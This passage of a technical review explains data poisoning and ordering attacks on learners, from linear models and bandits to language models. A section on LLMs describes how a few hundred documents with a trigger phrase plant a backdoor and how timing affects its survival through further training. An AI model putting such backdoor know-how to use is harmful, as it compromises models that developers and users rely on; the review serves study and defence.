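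*Learning to Read through Machine Teaching* uses two word distributions to reduce the search from 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences to about 2,000 numbers. These numbers determine both which words appear and when, so a gain over random sequences would reflect both the choice of words and their order. Shuffling the finished sequence would show how much of the gain depends on order.

A curriculum allows a cleaner test because two models can train on the same text in different orders. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) pretrained a model with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, sorted from easy to hard by one of six difficulty measures. The baseline used the same text in random order.

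For all but one of the measures, the easy-to-hard model was ahead for roughly the first 4 billion tokens. The gap then narrowed, and by the end the models were level or the easy-to-hard model was slightly ahead. Each ordering had only one training run, so a small difference at the end could be chance.

The early lead comes partly from a difference in training data, not just from its order. After 4 billion tokens, the easy-to-hard model has been trained on only the easier part of the text, while the random-order model has been trained on a mixture. They have been trained on the same data only once both runs are complete, and by then most of the advantage is gone. Someone who has to stop early may therefore benefit from easy text, but could get the same benefit by selecting that text and shuffling it.

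Sorting by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, gave a strong start and then a clear drop in performance. The researchers suspect the texts left for the end were noisy as well as difficult. They also tried mixing easy and hard text throughout training in a structured way. This helped consistently with two of the six measures, text length and how well the text compresses. With the other four, it did about as well as random order or slightly worse.

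The learning rate may also affect these results. Language-model training usually lowers it towards the end, so with an easy-to-hard order the model takes its smallest steps on the hardest texts. Mignacco and Mori found in their smaller networks that the best order depends on how the learning rate changes, and a curriculum that fails with one learning-rate schedule might work with another.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used much longer runs, with 300 billion tokens, and tested five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It compared random order with three curricula, based on the age at which people learn words, how common the words are, and the variety of verbs. Models went through the same broad phases of learning in every order. Under random order, models with 14 to 70 million parameters had noisier gradients, and models with up to 160 million showed stronger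 signs late in training that they were reaching their capacity. Additional runs with a billion parameters compared random order with the verb-based curriculum, and the results were consistent with order affecting stability mostly in small models.

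## How does an attacker use the same control problem?

An attacker who tampers with training data has the same control problem as a teacher, except that the target is harmful and the objective penalizes each change because someone might notice it. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, sets out the correspondence term by term. The learner and its update rule are the same in both problems, so if a teacher can easily steer a learner towards a good model, an attacker may be able to steer it towards a bad one just as easily.

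### The same problem with a different cost

| Term in control theory | Teaching | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| State | The learner's weights w(t) | The same |
| Input | The example the teacher shows | The altered example |
| Dynamics | The update rule f | The same |
| Limits on the input | Maximum sizes for x and y | Values that could pass as real data |
| Cost of each step | 1 per example, so short sequences are best | Usually the size of the change from the clean example |
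| Cost at the end | Infinite unless w(T) = w* | A measure of how far the learner is from doing the intended harm |

An attacker can often accept any of many models, while a teacher with a target model has to reach a single one. Suppose a spam filter with weights w blocks emails that score below zero. It gives an email x* a score of w·x* = −0.3, and the attacker wants to raise that to at least 0.1. The weights that achieve this fill a half-space, and any of them will do. If x* has length 1, the nearest are 0.4 away, in the direction of x*. Moving the weights only in that direction also makes the attack harder to spot, because the scores of all inputs at right angles to x* stay the same.

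Against a batch learner, the attacker chooses only once, as in batch teaching. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) still poses the problem of such attacks as one optimisation nested inside another.

### Altering examples as they arrive

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who can alter the examples in a data stream before they reach the learner. At each step an example *z* arrives, drawn at random from a distribution *P*. The attacker changes it to *a*, and the learner updates on *a*. The attacker knows the update rule, the learner's current weights and every example so far, but not *P* or the examples still to come.

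The state is the pair (w(t), z(t)). It includes the new example because the cost of turning z into a depends on z. The action is a(t), and the cost of a step is

λ·(harm not yet achieved) + (size of the change from z to a)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about harm compared with staying unnoticed. The first term can be the distance to a target model, for example. The attacker minimises the sum of these costs over time, and a cost t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as one now. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead has 37 per cent of its full weight.

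The attacker can't know which examples will arrive, so it needs a policy instead of a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues approximate one with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the system's new state. The attacker uses the examples seen so far as an estimate of P, samples a run of future examples from it, and works out the best alterations for the whole run. Each plan is a fixed list, but a wrong guess about future examples does limited damage because the next plan starts from the learner's real weights.

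An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to train a neural network as the policy. This doesn't require a formula for the learner's update rule, but the attacker must be able to try out alterations and see their effects.

### How much does it cost the attacker not to know the data?

Let ε be the total absolute difference between the attacker's estimate of P and the real P. It is 0 if the estimate is perfect and 2 if the two have nothing in common. If the cost of a single step lies between 0 and Cmax, Zhang and colleagues prove that planning with the estimate instead of the real P raises the total cost of the attack by at most

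γ·Cmax·ε/(1−γ)²

The bound grows in proportion to ε, so a better estimate of the data narrows the gap. But the total cost of any attack is at most Cmax/(1−γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below (1−γ)/γ. This threshold is about 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments.

A second theorem by Zhang and colleagues limits how far an attacker can fall short when the data are drawn from a finite list. For a list of 1,000 items, γ = 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, the limit becomes informative only after nearly 14 million observed examples. In the experiments on real data, attackers who saw only 1,000 examples in advance did nearly as well as one who knew the whole future stream. The limit is therefore far too loose to predict how well a real attack would work, and a defender can't rely on keeping the data secret.

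### Planned and greedy attacks

The simplest experiment uses a learner that sorts numbers into two clusters and keeps an estimate of each cluster's centre. The true centres are −1 and +1, the learner's estimates start at −2 and +2, and the attacker wants to move them to −3 and +3. All attackers face the same stream of 500 examples.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
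| Learned policy | 1,267 |
| Model predictive control, 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future examples | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker cut the cost by 7 per cent, while the planned attacks cut it by 65 per cent. The greedy attacker changed each example only slightly, too little to overcome the pull of the clean data. The planned attacks made large, high-cost changes at the start, which pushed the centres close to the attacker's targets, and then needed only small changes to hold them there.

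Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ten tasks with real data, such as banknotes, sonar signals and handwritten digits. Five used this kind of clustering and five used logistic regression. On every task, the greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack. Model predictive control matched the attacker who knew the future on all seven tasks where it could plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three, it could plan only 20 steps ahead in the time allowed, and the learned policy did better.

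*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion about greedy attacks. Its attacker changes the labels but not the inputs. In linear regression, a greedy attack produced almost the same path of weights as an attack that knew all future data, with only a slightly higher running cost. The greedy attack also did better than one trained by reinforcement learning.

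### Why the two studies disagree about greedy

The main reason is probably that the two groups define "greedy" differently. The greedy attacker of Zhang and colleagues minimises the cost of the current step. The greedy attacker of Margiotta and colleagues minimises the cost of the current change plus the weighted harm at the next step, using a weight that the attacker tunes beforehand.

The one-weight learner from the first section, w(t+1) = (1 − η)w(t) + ηy, shows how much this matters. Here η is 0.01, every clean label is 0, and the attacker wants w = 1. The penalty at each step is 10(w − 1)² for the harm not yet achieved, plus the square of the change to the label.

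| Attacker | Label once the learner settles | Learner's weight | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Greedy, next step counted once | 0.09 | 0.09 | 8.3 |
| Greedy, next step counted 100 times | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The cost in the last row is also the lowest that any constant label can achieve in the long run. The full cost of changing a label comes immediately, but the weight moves by only one per cent of the change, and the effect then fades over roughly 100 steps. An attacker who considers only the next step therefore counts about a hundredth of the benefit. Counting that benefit 100 times corrects the mistake without any planning.

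Margiotta and colleagues derive the same correction for linear regression with very large batches, where the best weight equals the time the learner takes to forget a change, which is 50 with their settings. By a rough calculation, the greedy attacker in the cluster experiment also accounted for at most about a fiftieth of the benefit, because its learning rate and discount were both one per cent per step. But the attacker tunes the weight by simulating the learner's future on past data, so the calibrated rule includes some of the planning that the simple rule lacks.

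Zhang and colleagues' cost formula for logistic regression measures harm using the weights from before the update, which the current change can't affect. A greedy attacker who followed this formula exactly would change nothing. The paper reports that the greedy attack does slightly better than no attack, so the code may differ from the formula. Either way, the greedy attack is a weak baseline for judging a planned attack.

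Other differences could also matter:

- Zhang and colleagues add up costs from the start of the attack, over 300 or 500 steps, so reaching the target quickly is worth a lot. Margiotta and colleagues judge the attack after the learner has settled, by averaging the last 1,000 of 100,000 steps.
- Margiotta and colleagues alter labels, which affect the update in a simpler way than the inputs that Zhang and colleagues alter.
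- Margiotta and colleagues let the learner converge on clean data before the attack, while the learner in the other study starts from random weights or away from the true ones.

Neither study tries its own definition of greedy on the other's attack, which would be the direct test. The good result also doesn't mean that calibrated greedy attacks are always close to the best. Greedy teaching used up to 31 times too many examples on least-squares tasks that had no cost for changing examples, so reweighting that cost against the harm would not have helped there. In batch poisoning, *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) gives a small case in which adding the best single point and then the best second one does not produce the best pair.

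### The critical attack strength

Margiotta and colleagues also found that a learner's accuracy can collapse once the attack is strong enough. Their attacker replaces each true label with a mixture, (1 − a) times the true label plus a times the attacker's target label. A parameter C sets the penalty for large values of a, and the strength of the attack is 1/C.

With very large batches, the learner settles a fraction a of the way from the true model to the attacker's target. The cost per step is then proportional to

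(1 − a)² + Ca²

which is smallest at a = 1/(1 + C). The one-weight learner above is the case C = 0.1, which gives 0.91 again.

An attacker who wants every prediction reversed sets the target to −w*, where w* here stands for the true model. The learner settles at (1 − 2a)w*. At C = 1.1 this is 0.05w*, which still gives every input the right sign, so the classifier is 100 per cent accurate. At C = 0.9 it is −0.05w*, and accuracy is zero. The weights barely change between the two cases, but accuracy drops sharply because it depends only on the sign of the prediction, which flips when a passes one half.

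The altered labels are (1 − 2a) times the true ones, so with large batches accuracy collapses exactly when the attacker is willing to give every example a label with the wrong sign. This sudden collapse also depends on the target. If the target were at right angles to the true model and had the same length, the weights would turn gradually as the attack grew stronger, and accuracy would fall gradually.

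Smaller batches help the attacker, because it can fit each change to the examples in the batch. For normally distributed inputs and a batch of P examples, the learner's average weights under a greedy attack lie a fraction

1/(1 + C·P/(P + 2))

of the way to the target. With C = 1, this is 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. The average weights cross the halfway point at C = 3 when the learner takes one example at a time, so a weaker attack is enough, though the fall in accuracy is also smoother because the weights fluctuate more. An attacker who can choose a separate change for every example gets the same advantage in a batch of any size.

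Margiotta and colleagues saw a similar collapse with real images when they attacked learners that had no defence. They used handwritten 1s and 7s to attack a logistic regression and a small convolutional network, and photographs of cats and dogs to attack two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. In the larger networks, only the last layer was still learning during the attack.

### What does the attacker need?

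Both studies assume a powerful attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker can read the learner's weights and change every example before the learner sees it. It also needs time to plan. They gave model predictive control up to 24 hours on a 12-core computer for 300 examples with at most 30 features each, or nearly five minutes per example. That attacker would be too slow for a fast stream, although faster hardware and a policy trained in advance both reduce the problem.

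Hiding the weights is a limited defense, because an attacker can recover a linear learner's weights from its answers, just as a teacher can. For this reason, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, put no limits on the attacker's information when they calculate the worst case. Large networks are harder to control in practice because the attacker has to track more weights. Margiotta and colleagues couldn't compute the attack with full knowledge of the future even for a two-layer network, and their reinforcement-learning attacker could observe only that network's output weights.

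### Making the learner harder to control

As a general defence, Zhu suggests limiting how controllable the learner is. He doesn't develop this idea, but the linear models show which limits matter.

Reducing the share of examples an attacker can alter is a very effective defence. Margiotta and colleagues show that if the attacker can reach only a fraction ρ of a large batch, and doesn't adjust its strategy to compensate, the effect is the same as raising the penalty on its actions from C to C/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, reversing the learner's predictions takes an attack ten times as strong. The attacker also has to use absurd labels, moving each label it alters about five times as far as the label it wants. If the learner rejects labels beyond the one the attacker wants, the weights can get only a tenth of the way to the target, and in the reversed-label case the learner would still classify everything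 correctly. Limits on the size of inputs and labels also restrict how fast an attacker can lengthen the weights, just as they restrict a teacher.

A lower learning rate mostly delays the attack. If the clean labels for the earlier one-weight learner are all 0 and the attacker sets one label in ten to 1, the weight settles at about 0.1 whatever the learning rate is. It gets halfway there after about 69 examples with η = 0.01 and 693 with η = 0.001. The delay is useful if someone is watching for attacks, but it also makes the learner ten times slower to pick up real changes in the data.

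Data filters shrink the set of examples an attacker can use, at the price of losing some honest ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, work out this trade-off for data in which rare, extreme values carry useful information. Suppose the learner needs the average of some quantity, and the chance that a clean value exceeds u falls as 1/u^q. A filter that cuts values down to at most τ shifts the clean average by about 1/τ^(q−1). If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and as extreme as the filter permits, they shift it by about ετ. A stricter filter makes the second error smaller and the first one larger. The two balance when τ is about ε^(−1/q), and the extra loss, which grows with the square of the error, is then proportional to

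ε^(2−2/q)

For q = 2, a tenfold cut in the share of poisoned data reduces the extra loss only tenfold. Halder and colleagues show that the extra loss would normally fall a hundredfold in a smooth problem without such extremes. These figures apply when data is plentiful. When the number of examples is only proportional to the number of weights, the exponent drops to q/(q + 2), and the same cut reduces the extra loss by a factor of about three.

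### Certified defences and their price

A certified defence comes with a proof that limits how much harm any attack within stated limits can do. According to Bose and colleagues, earlier certificates covered attackers who alter a dataset before training, and theirs is the first general method for certifying defences against attackers who watch the learner and react. At each step, there is a fixed probability that the attacker supplies the example. Otherwise, the learner gets a clean one.

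To find a bound, the defender chooses any function u(w) of the learner's weights. If ℓ(w) is the harm at w, then the average harm over a long run is at most the maximum, over all weights w and all examples the attacker could supply, of

(expected u after the update) − u(w) + ℓ(w)

This is because the changes in u add up to the difference between its last and first values. If u stays bounded, the average change approaches zero over a long run, leaving only the average of ℓ. The defender then looks for the u that gives the lowest bound.

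For example, suppose a learner estimates an average by w(t+1) = (1 − η)w(t) + ηz. The clean examples average zero, and the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the examples, each between −1 and 1. If the harm is w and we choose u(w) = w/η, the terms in w cancel, leaving the expected value of z, which is at most 0.05. No attack can therefore make the estimate average more than 0.05 in the long run. Always sending 1 achieves this average, so watching the learner gives the attacker no advantage in this case.

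The defender can lower the bound with a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression. If the penalty's strength σ is 1, the bound falls to 0.025. But a learner whose clean data average 0.5 will then settle at 0.25 even when nobody attacks it, so the defence does ten times as much damage as the reduction in harm it guarantees. Bose and colleagues build this trade-off into the design of the learner by minimising

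(loss on clean data) + κ·(certified bound)

where κ says how much the designer fears an attack. They can compute the bounds for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, with either a penalty or added noise as the defence, and leave other learners to future work.

That drawback matters because some attacks leave no better option. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study a learner that trains on one task after another while a penalty keeps its weights close to their previous values. They ask when the learner is still guaranteed to converge to the right model, assuming all the clean tasks have the same distribution.

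| Altered tasks | Size of the changes | Average of the changes | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Not zero | No general guarantee possible |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Any | No general guarantee possible |
| A constant number | Unlimited | Any | Guaranteed |
| A constant share | Limited | Zero | Guaranteed, and fast |

"Unlimited" means the attacker's budget for each altered task grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. The top row is the serious case because a small shift that always goes the same way looks just like a real change in the data, while changes that average zero can cancel out over time. A penalty strong enough to block such a shift would also stop the learner from adapting to real changes.

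When the attacker alters only a few tasks, the learner can reject those that cause unusually large jumps in its weights. But an unaltered task can also cause a large jump by correcting errors that earlier attacks introduced into the model. Hu and Duan therefore use a test based on two successive updates, in which the effect of anything earlier cancels out.

### Poisoning large language models

The largest published experiments on poisoning during pretraining scattered poisoned documents at random, without any of this planning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after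 a particular trigger phrase. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, and 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

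This seems to conflict with the linear models, in which the attacker's share is what counts. One possible explanation is that clean data don't counteract a backdoor. If one entry of a least-squares learner's input records whether the trigger is present, clean examples have a zero there and never change the weight on that entry, however many there are. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples. But model size can't explain why the number of poisoned documents still mattered more than the percentage when they trained their two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text.

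Halder and colleagues studied general damage rather than backdoors. They trained language models on text with a controlled share of random corruption and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew as a power of the share, with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time. Together, the two studies suggest that the number of poisoned documents determines whether a backdoor forms, while their share of the data determines how much the model's overall performance drops.

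Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their proportion in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a large effect, as it would for a simple learner. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

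Further training weakened the backdoors. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a backdoor that switched the language weakened slowly as training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues then trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5-turbo after 100 such examples. This training opposed the backdoor's behaviour quite directly, so ordinary safety training might weaken it less. Souly and colleagues did not show an attack that survives the whole process used to build a commercial model.

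### Do these attacks use sequential control?

The attacks on language models don't use sequential control, which would mean choosing later documents based on the effects of earlier ones. The attacker writes all the documents before training begins, never sees the learner's weights, and can't choose when each document appears. The results therefore show how little an attacker needs without such control, and leave open how much it would add.

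The timing of poisoned examples seems to matter. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, putting all the poisoned examples at the start mostly failed, because later clean training removed the backdoor. Putting them at the end worked if there were at least 100 and the learning rate stayed constant, but did much worse when the rate fell towards zero. Both results fit a learner that gives recent examples more weight and takes steps proportional to the learning rate. This doesn't easily explain why twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start in some runs but not at the end, as if the clean fine-tuning in between had made the behaviour harder to learn. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

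Work on other kinds of training data also leaves out sequential control. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) examines how few comparisons between answers an attacker must add to make a learner adopt a chosen policy. This is a teaching problem with a harmful target, but the attacker supplies the whole dataset at once and knows the environment fully. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), lists attacks that build up over successive updates as a subject for future research. The closest published tests of sequential control are still those by Zhang and colleagues on small learners and by Margiotta and colleagues on image networks.

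## Can a learner be harmed without changing its examples?

An attacker can damage a neural network by changing only the order of its training data. If the learner acts and receives rewards, the attacker can steer it by altering only the rewards. In both cases, each example or reward can look normal by itself.

### Why random order matters

A network usually trains in epochs, each of which goes through the whole dataset once in small random batches. Let L_j be the average loss on batch j, and L the average over all N batches. If every batch is equally likely to come next, the expected gradient is

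(1/N) · sum over j of ∇L_j = ∇L

so the learner's step is right on average. One batch may point well away from ∇L, but with random batches these errors tend to cancel out.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, expand the effect of a whole epoch in powers of the learning rate:

w(N+1) = w(1) − η · (sum over j of ∇L_j) + η² · (sum over j, and over k < j, of H_j∇L_k) + smaller terms

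Here H_j is the Hessian of L_j, and all gradients and Hessians are evaluated at the starting weights w(1). Only the double sum depends on the order of the batches, because it pairs each batch with just the ones before it.

For the one-weight learner from the first section, the double sum is −1 when the labels are 1 and then 0, and 0 when they are reversed, so the final weights differ by η², as before. An epoch of 1,000 batches has 499,500 such pairs, so the order can matter even when η is small.

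### Sorting clean data by loss

Calculating the double sum for a real network takes a lot of computation. Shumailov and colleagues sort the data by loss instead, since large errors usually come with large gradients. They tried running from low loss to high, from high to low, and two patterns that alternate between the extremes. They also varied what the attacker can move:

- Reordering changes the sequence of the batches but not their contents.
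- Reshuffling moves examples between batches, still using each example once per epoch.
- Replacement can repeat some examples and leave others out.

An attacker without access to the real network can train a small stand-in network on the same batches as they pass through, then sort the data by the stand-in's losses. It collects the data during the first epoch and starts the attack in the second. On CIFAR-10, reshuffling by the stand-in's losses worked about as well as reshuffling by the real network's, even though the stand-in was a much weaker classifier. The attacker needs only a rough ranking of the examples, which is far less information than a greedy teacher needs.

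The table shows test accuracy in per cent for batches of 32. The ranges cover the four sorting rules. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and AGNews contains news articles labelled by topic.

| Data and network | Random order | Reordered batches | Reshuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5 | 78.2–79.7 | 26.1–31.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 51.5–54.0 | 18.0–31.4 |
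| AGNews, small text classifier | 90.9 | 90.4–91.8 | 56.5–89.2 |

The last column understates the damage to the image networks because it shows each network's best result, which Shumailov and colleagues say came from the first epoch, before the attack began. In almost all later epochs, these networks did little better than guessing.

The middle column probably overstates the effect of reordering. In these runs, the attacker recorded the batches from the first epoch and replayed them in every later one, so each image kept the same random crop and rotation instead of looking slightly different each time. When the batches were new in each epoch, reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Most of the loss in the table therefore seems to come from the replay. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training data also rose from 95.5 to over 99 per cent, which is consistent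 with the network memorising the repeated images. Replaying the same batches in random order would test this explanation directly, but the main results don't include that experiment.

Reshuffling still cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 55 to 80 points with new data in each epoch. Reordering does less harm because it can only rearrange batches that averaging has already made similar. The average loss of a random batch of 32 varies only about a sixth as much as the loss of a single example. Reshuffling groups the hard examples together and the easy ones together, which makes the batches very different.

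Shumailov and colleagues prove a version of this for a learner with one weight and normally distributed gradients. Let μ be the average batch gradient, σ the spread of the batch gradients, and M and m the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. Sorting is certain to increase the expected order-dependent term if

σ/μ ≥ √π · (M/m − 1)

If the curvature varies by a factor of two, the spread σ has to be at least 1.8 times the average gradient μ. Averaging over a random batch shrinks σ but doesn't change μ, so the condition is harder to meet.

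A short attack can also have lasting effects. In another test on CIFAR-10, the attacker controlled the order only in the tenth epoch, and the order was random in the others. The attack undid much of the network's progress. When the attacker sorted that epoch's batches from low to high loss, the network was still 3 points behind at epoch 100.

### Planting a behaviour with clean images

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images with correct labels. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the network trains on images that carry a trigger pattern and a false label. Here the attacker computes the update those images would cause, then looks for a batch of clean images that causes a similar update. This is pool-based teaching with a harmful target, because the attacker chooses real examples based on the direction they move the weights.

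They tested this on VGG16, another image network, after it had trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. The trigger was a flag-like pattern over the image. The table shows how often the network assigned the attacker's chosen label to images with the trigger.

| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data in random order | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Chosen clean data, attacker sees the network | 91% | 77% | 69% |
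| Chosen clean data, attacker uses a stand-in | 56% | 49% | 68% |
| Images altered with the trigger | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 80 per cent, so a normal test would not reveal the attack. But the results for chosen clean data varied a lot between target labels, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points. A trigger made of nine white lines worked much less well, reaching 34 per cent at best when the attacker could see the network and 18 per cent when the attacker used a stand-in.

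These results come from replacement, although Shumailov and colleagues describe the data as "only reordered". The attacker chooses which examples appear and how often, which gives it more control than choosing only their order. It also needs a suitable pool of examples because, as in combination-based teaching, clean examples can't produce an update in a direction their gradients don't span.

The only text models in these experiments were small news classifiers, so the experiments don't show how well an ordering attack would work on a large language model. Fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues show that timing can decide whether a backdoor survives, but their attacker also added poisoned examples. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) also cites the use of reordering to make a model less accurate for particular groups of people.

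### Protecting the order

Computers normally shuffle data with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can reproduce the sequence. Prabhu and colleagues found weak seeding in several common machine-learning libraries. Keras, for example, uses a fixed piece of text as its default seed, and PyTorch uses the system time on 32-bit Windows. If the seed is a clock reading in microseconds and an attacker knows the ten-second window in which it was taken, only about 10 million seeds are possible.

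An attacker who controls the shuffling software can choose the order of the examples directly. An attacker who only knows the order in advance, but can add examples, could time them to do the most harm.

One defence is to let others check how the training data was shuffled. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) derives the order from a seed tied to the dataset, so the person training the model can't simply choose it. The dataset must be large enough that nobody can search through the possible orders for a harmful one. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) derives the order from a hash, a short fingerprint of data the trainer has already committed to. This prevents ordering attacks but not data poisoning. Deriving the seed takes little computation, but proving to an outsider that a whole training run used it takes much more work.

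*zkUnlearner* (2025) deals with trainers who must prove they have removed an example's influence from a model. It chooses batches at random with a cryptographic function, so the trainer can't manipulate the choice and anyone can check it. A dishonest trainer can still exploit other examples with almost the same gradient as the removed one, whatever the order. The method therefore also requires the trainer to prove how similar the updates are, and flags suspicious examples.

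Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, which finds the random functions in a machine-learning library and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. They describe the slowdown as moderate. Testing the quality of the random numbers during training slows the program significantly, though testing only some of them reduces the slowdown. These tests examine the generator's output, so they could miss software that draws good random numbers and then ignores them when building batches.

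Checking the batches would catch some of these cases. If losses are roughly normally distributed, a batch of 32 from the hardest tenth of the data has an average loss about ten standard deviations above what random batches produce. With ten equally common classes, the chance that a random batch of 32 contains only one class is about 1 in 10³¹. Counting how often each example appears would reveal replacement if the learner is supposed to use each example once per epoch. Reordering is harder to spot because every batch is typical, so the test has to compare neighbouring batches, whose losses are similar in sorted data but unrelated in random data. These checks need little extra computation because the learner calculates the losses anyway, but an attacker who knows the test can use a milder ordering that passes it.

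Larger batches are a less dependable defence. In a regression with two parameters, a learner given sorted examples one at a time kept circling the solution, but it converged with batches of four. Averaging over a batch helps only if its contents are random, however. When the attacker reshuffled new CIFAR-100 data in each epoch, accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points with batches of 32 and by 57 to 62 points with batches of 128. Larger batches also use more memory and give the learner fewer updates per epoch.

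### Steering a learner through its rewards

A bandit algorithm might choose between adverts, with each advert as an arm and each click as a reward. Zhu treats an attack on its rewards as a control problem:

- The state is the number of times the learner has pulled each arm, the average reward from each, and the arm it has just chosen.
- The input is an amount u that the attacker adds to the reward before the learner sees it.
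- The dynamics are the learner's update of that arm's average, followed by its next choice.
- The cost of each round is u², plus a penalty λ if the learner chose any arm other than the attacker's target.

The attacker sets u after the learner has chosen its arm, so an attacker who considers only the current round would always choose u = 0.

Suppose the learner has pulled an arm ten times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the target arm's average is 0.5. On the next pull, the attacker has to turn a reward of 0.6 into −0.5 to make the averages equal. The penalty for this change is 1.1² = 1.21. If λ is 0.1, the change is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 13 pulls of the wrong arm.

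The total change can be small. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied two common algorithms in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. The ε-greedy algorithm normally chooses the arm with the best average so far, but sometimes tries one at random. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often.

The attacker never touches the target arm's rewards. When the learner tries another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's. It doesn't know the true averages, so it estimates them from past rewards and leaves a safety margin.

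In one simulation, the target arm's average reward was 0.1 lower than the other arm's. Over 10,000 rounds, an ε-greedy learner chose the target 6 times without the attack and 9,994 times with it. Under attack, the learner chose the other arm only six times, so the attacker had only six rewards to change. If the attacker had known the gap, it could have lowered each of them by slightly more than 0.1, or about 0.6 in total. Raising the target's rewards instead would have required adding 0.1 almost every round, or about 1,000 in total.

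Jun and colleagues prove that the total change to the rewards grows only as log T over T rounds if the learner's chance of exploring falls as 1/t. The attacker has few rewards to falsify because a good bandit algorithm soon stops trying arms that look bad. Attacking UCB also takes a total change of order log T. In one attack on UCB over ten million rounds, the learner pulled the non-target arm only twice. Without the attack, it pulled the target arm only 156 times.

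An attacker who knows the number of rounds, T, in advance can reduce the total for UCB to the order of √(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack that achieves the same growth without fixing T beforehand. Increasing T from 10,000 to 10 million multiplies log T by 1.75 but √(log T) by only 1.32.

Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every choice and reward and can lower a reward by any amount. Real rewards may be limited, for example to 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Such limits may slow an attack without preventing it. If 10 per cent of users click the target advert and 30 per cent click the others, an attacker can make the target look best by erasing the clicks on the others.

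### Teaching and attacking Q-learners

Engineers also add rewards to help a learner, a practice called reward shaping, and normally choose rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* works out how quickly a teacher can get a learner to follow any chosen policy, good or bad.

The learner moves between S states and has A actions in each. With probability 1 − ε, it takes the action with the highest value in its table, and otherwise it tries another at random. After H steps, the episode ends and the learner starts again. D is the number of steps on the shortest path to the state that is hardest to reach, and p is the smallest nonzero probability of moving from one state to another.

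The teaching dimension is the expected number of steps the best teacher needs in the worst case. The last column of the table uses S = 10, A = 4, H = 20, D = 5, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.5. The formulas for Levels 3 and 4 leave out a constant factor.

| Level | What the teacher controls | Steps needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States, actions and rewards | S | 10 |
| 2 | States and rewards | S(A − 1) | 30 |
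| 3 | Rewards, and which of the possible next states occurs | SAH · (1/(1 − ε))^D | about 1,400 |
| 4 | Rewards only | SAH · (1/((1 − ε)p))^D | about 43,000 |

At Level 1, the teacher puts the learner in each state once, makes it take the desired action, and gives a reward large enough to rank that action first in that state. At Level 2, the learner picks its own actions, so if the desired action ranks last, the teacher may have to punish the other A − 1 actions one by one.

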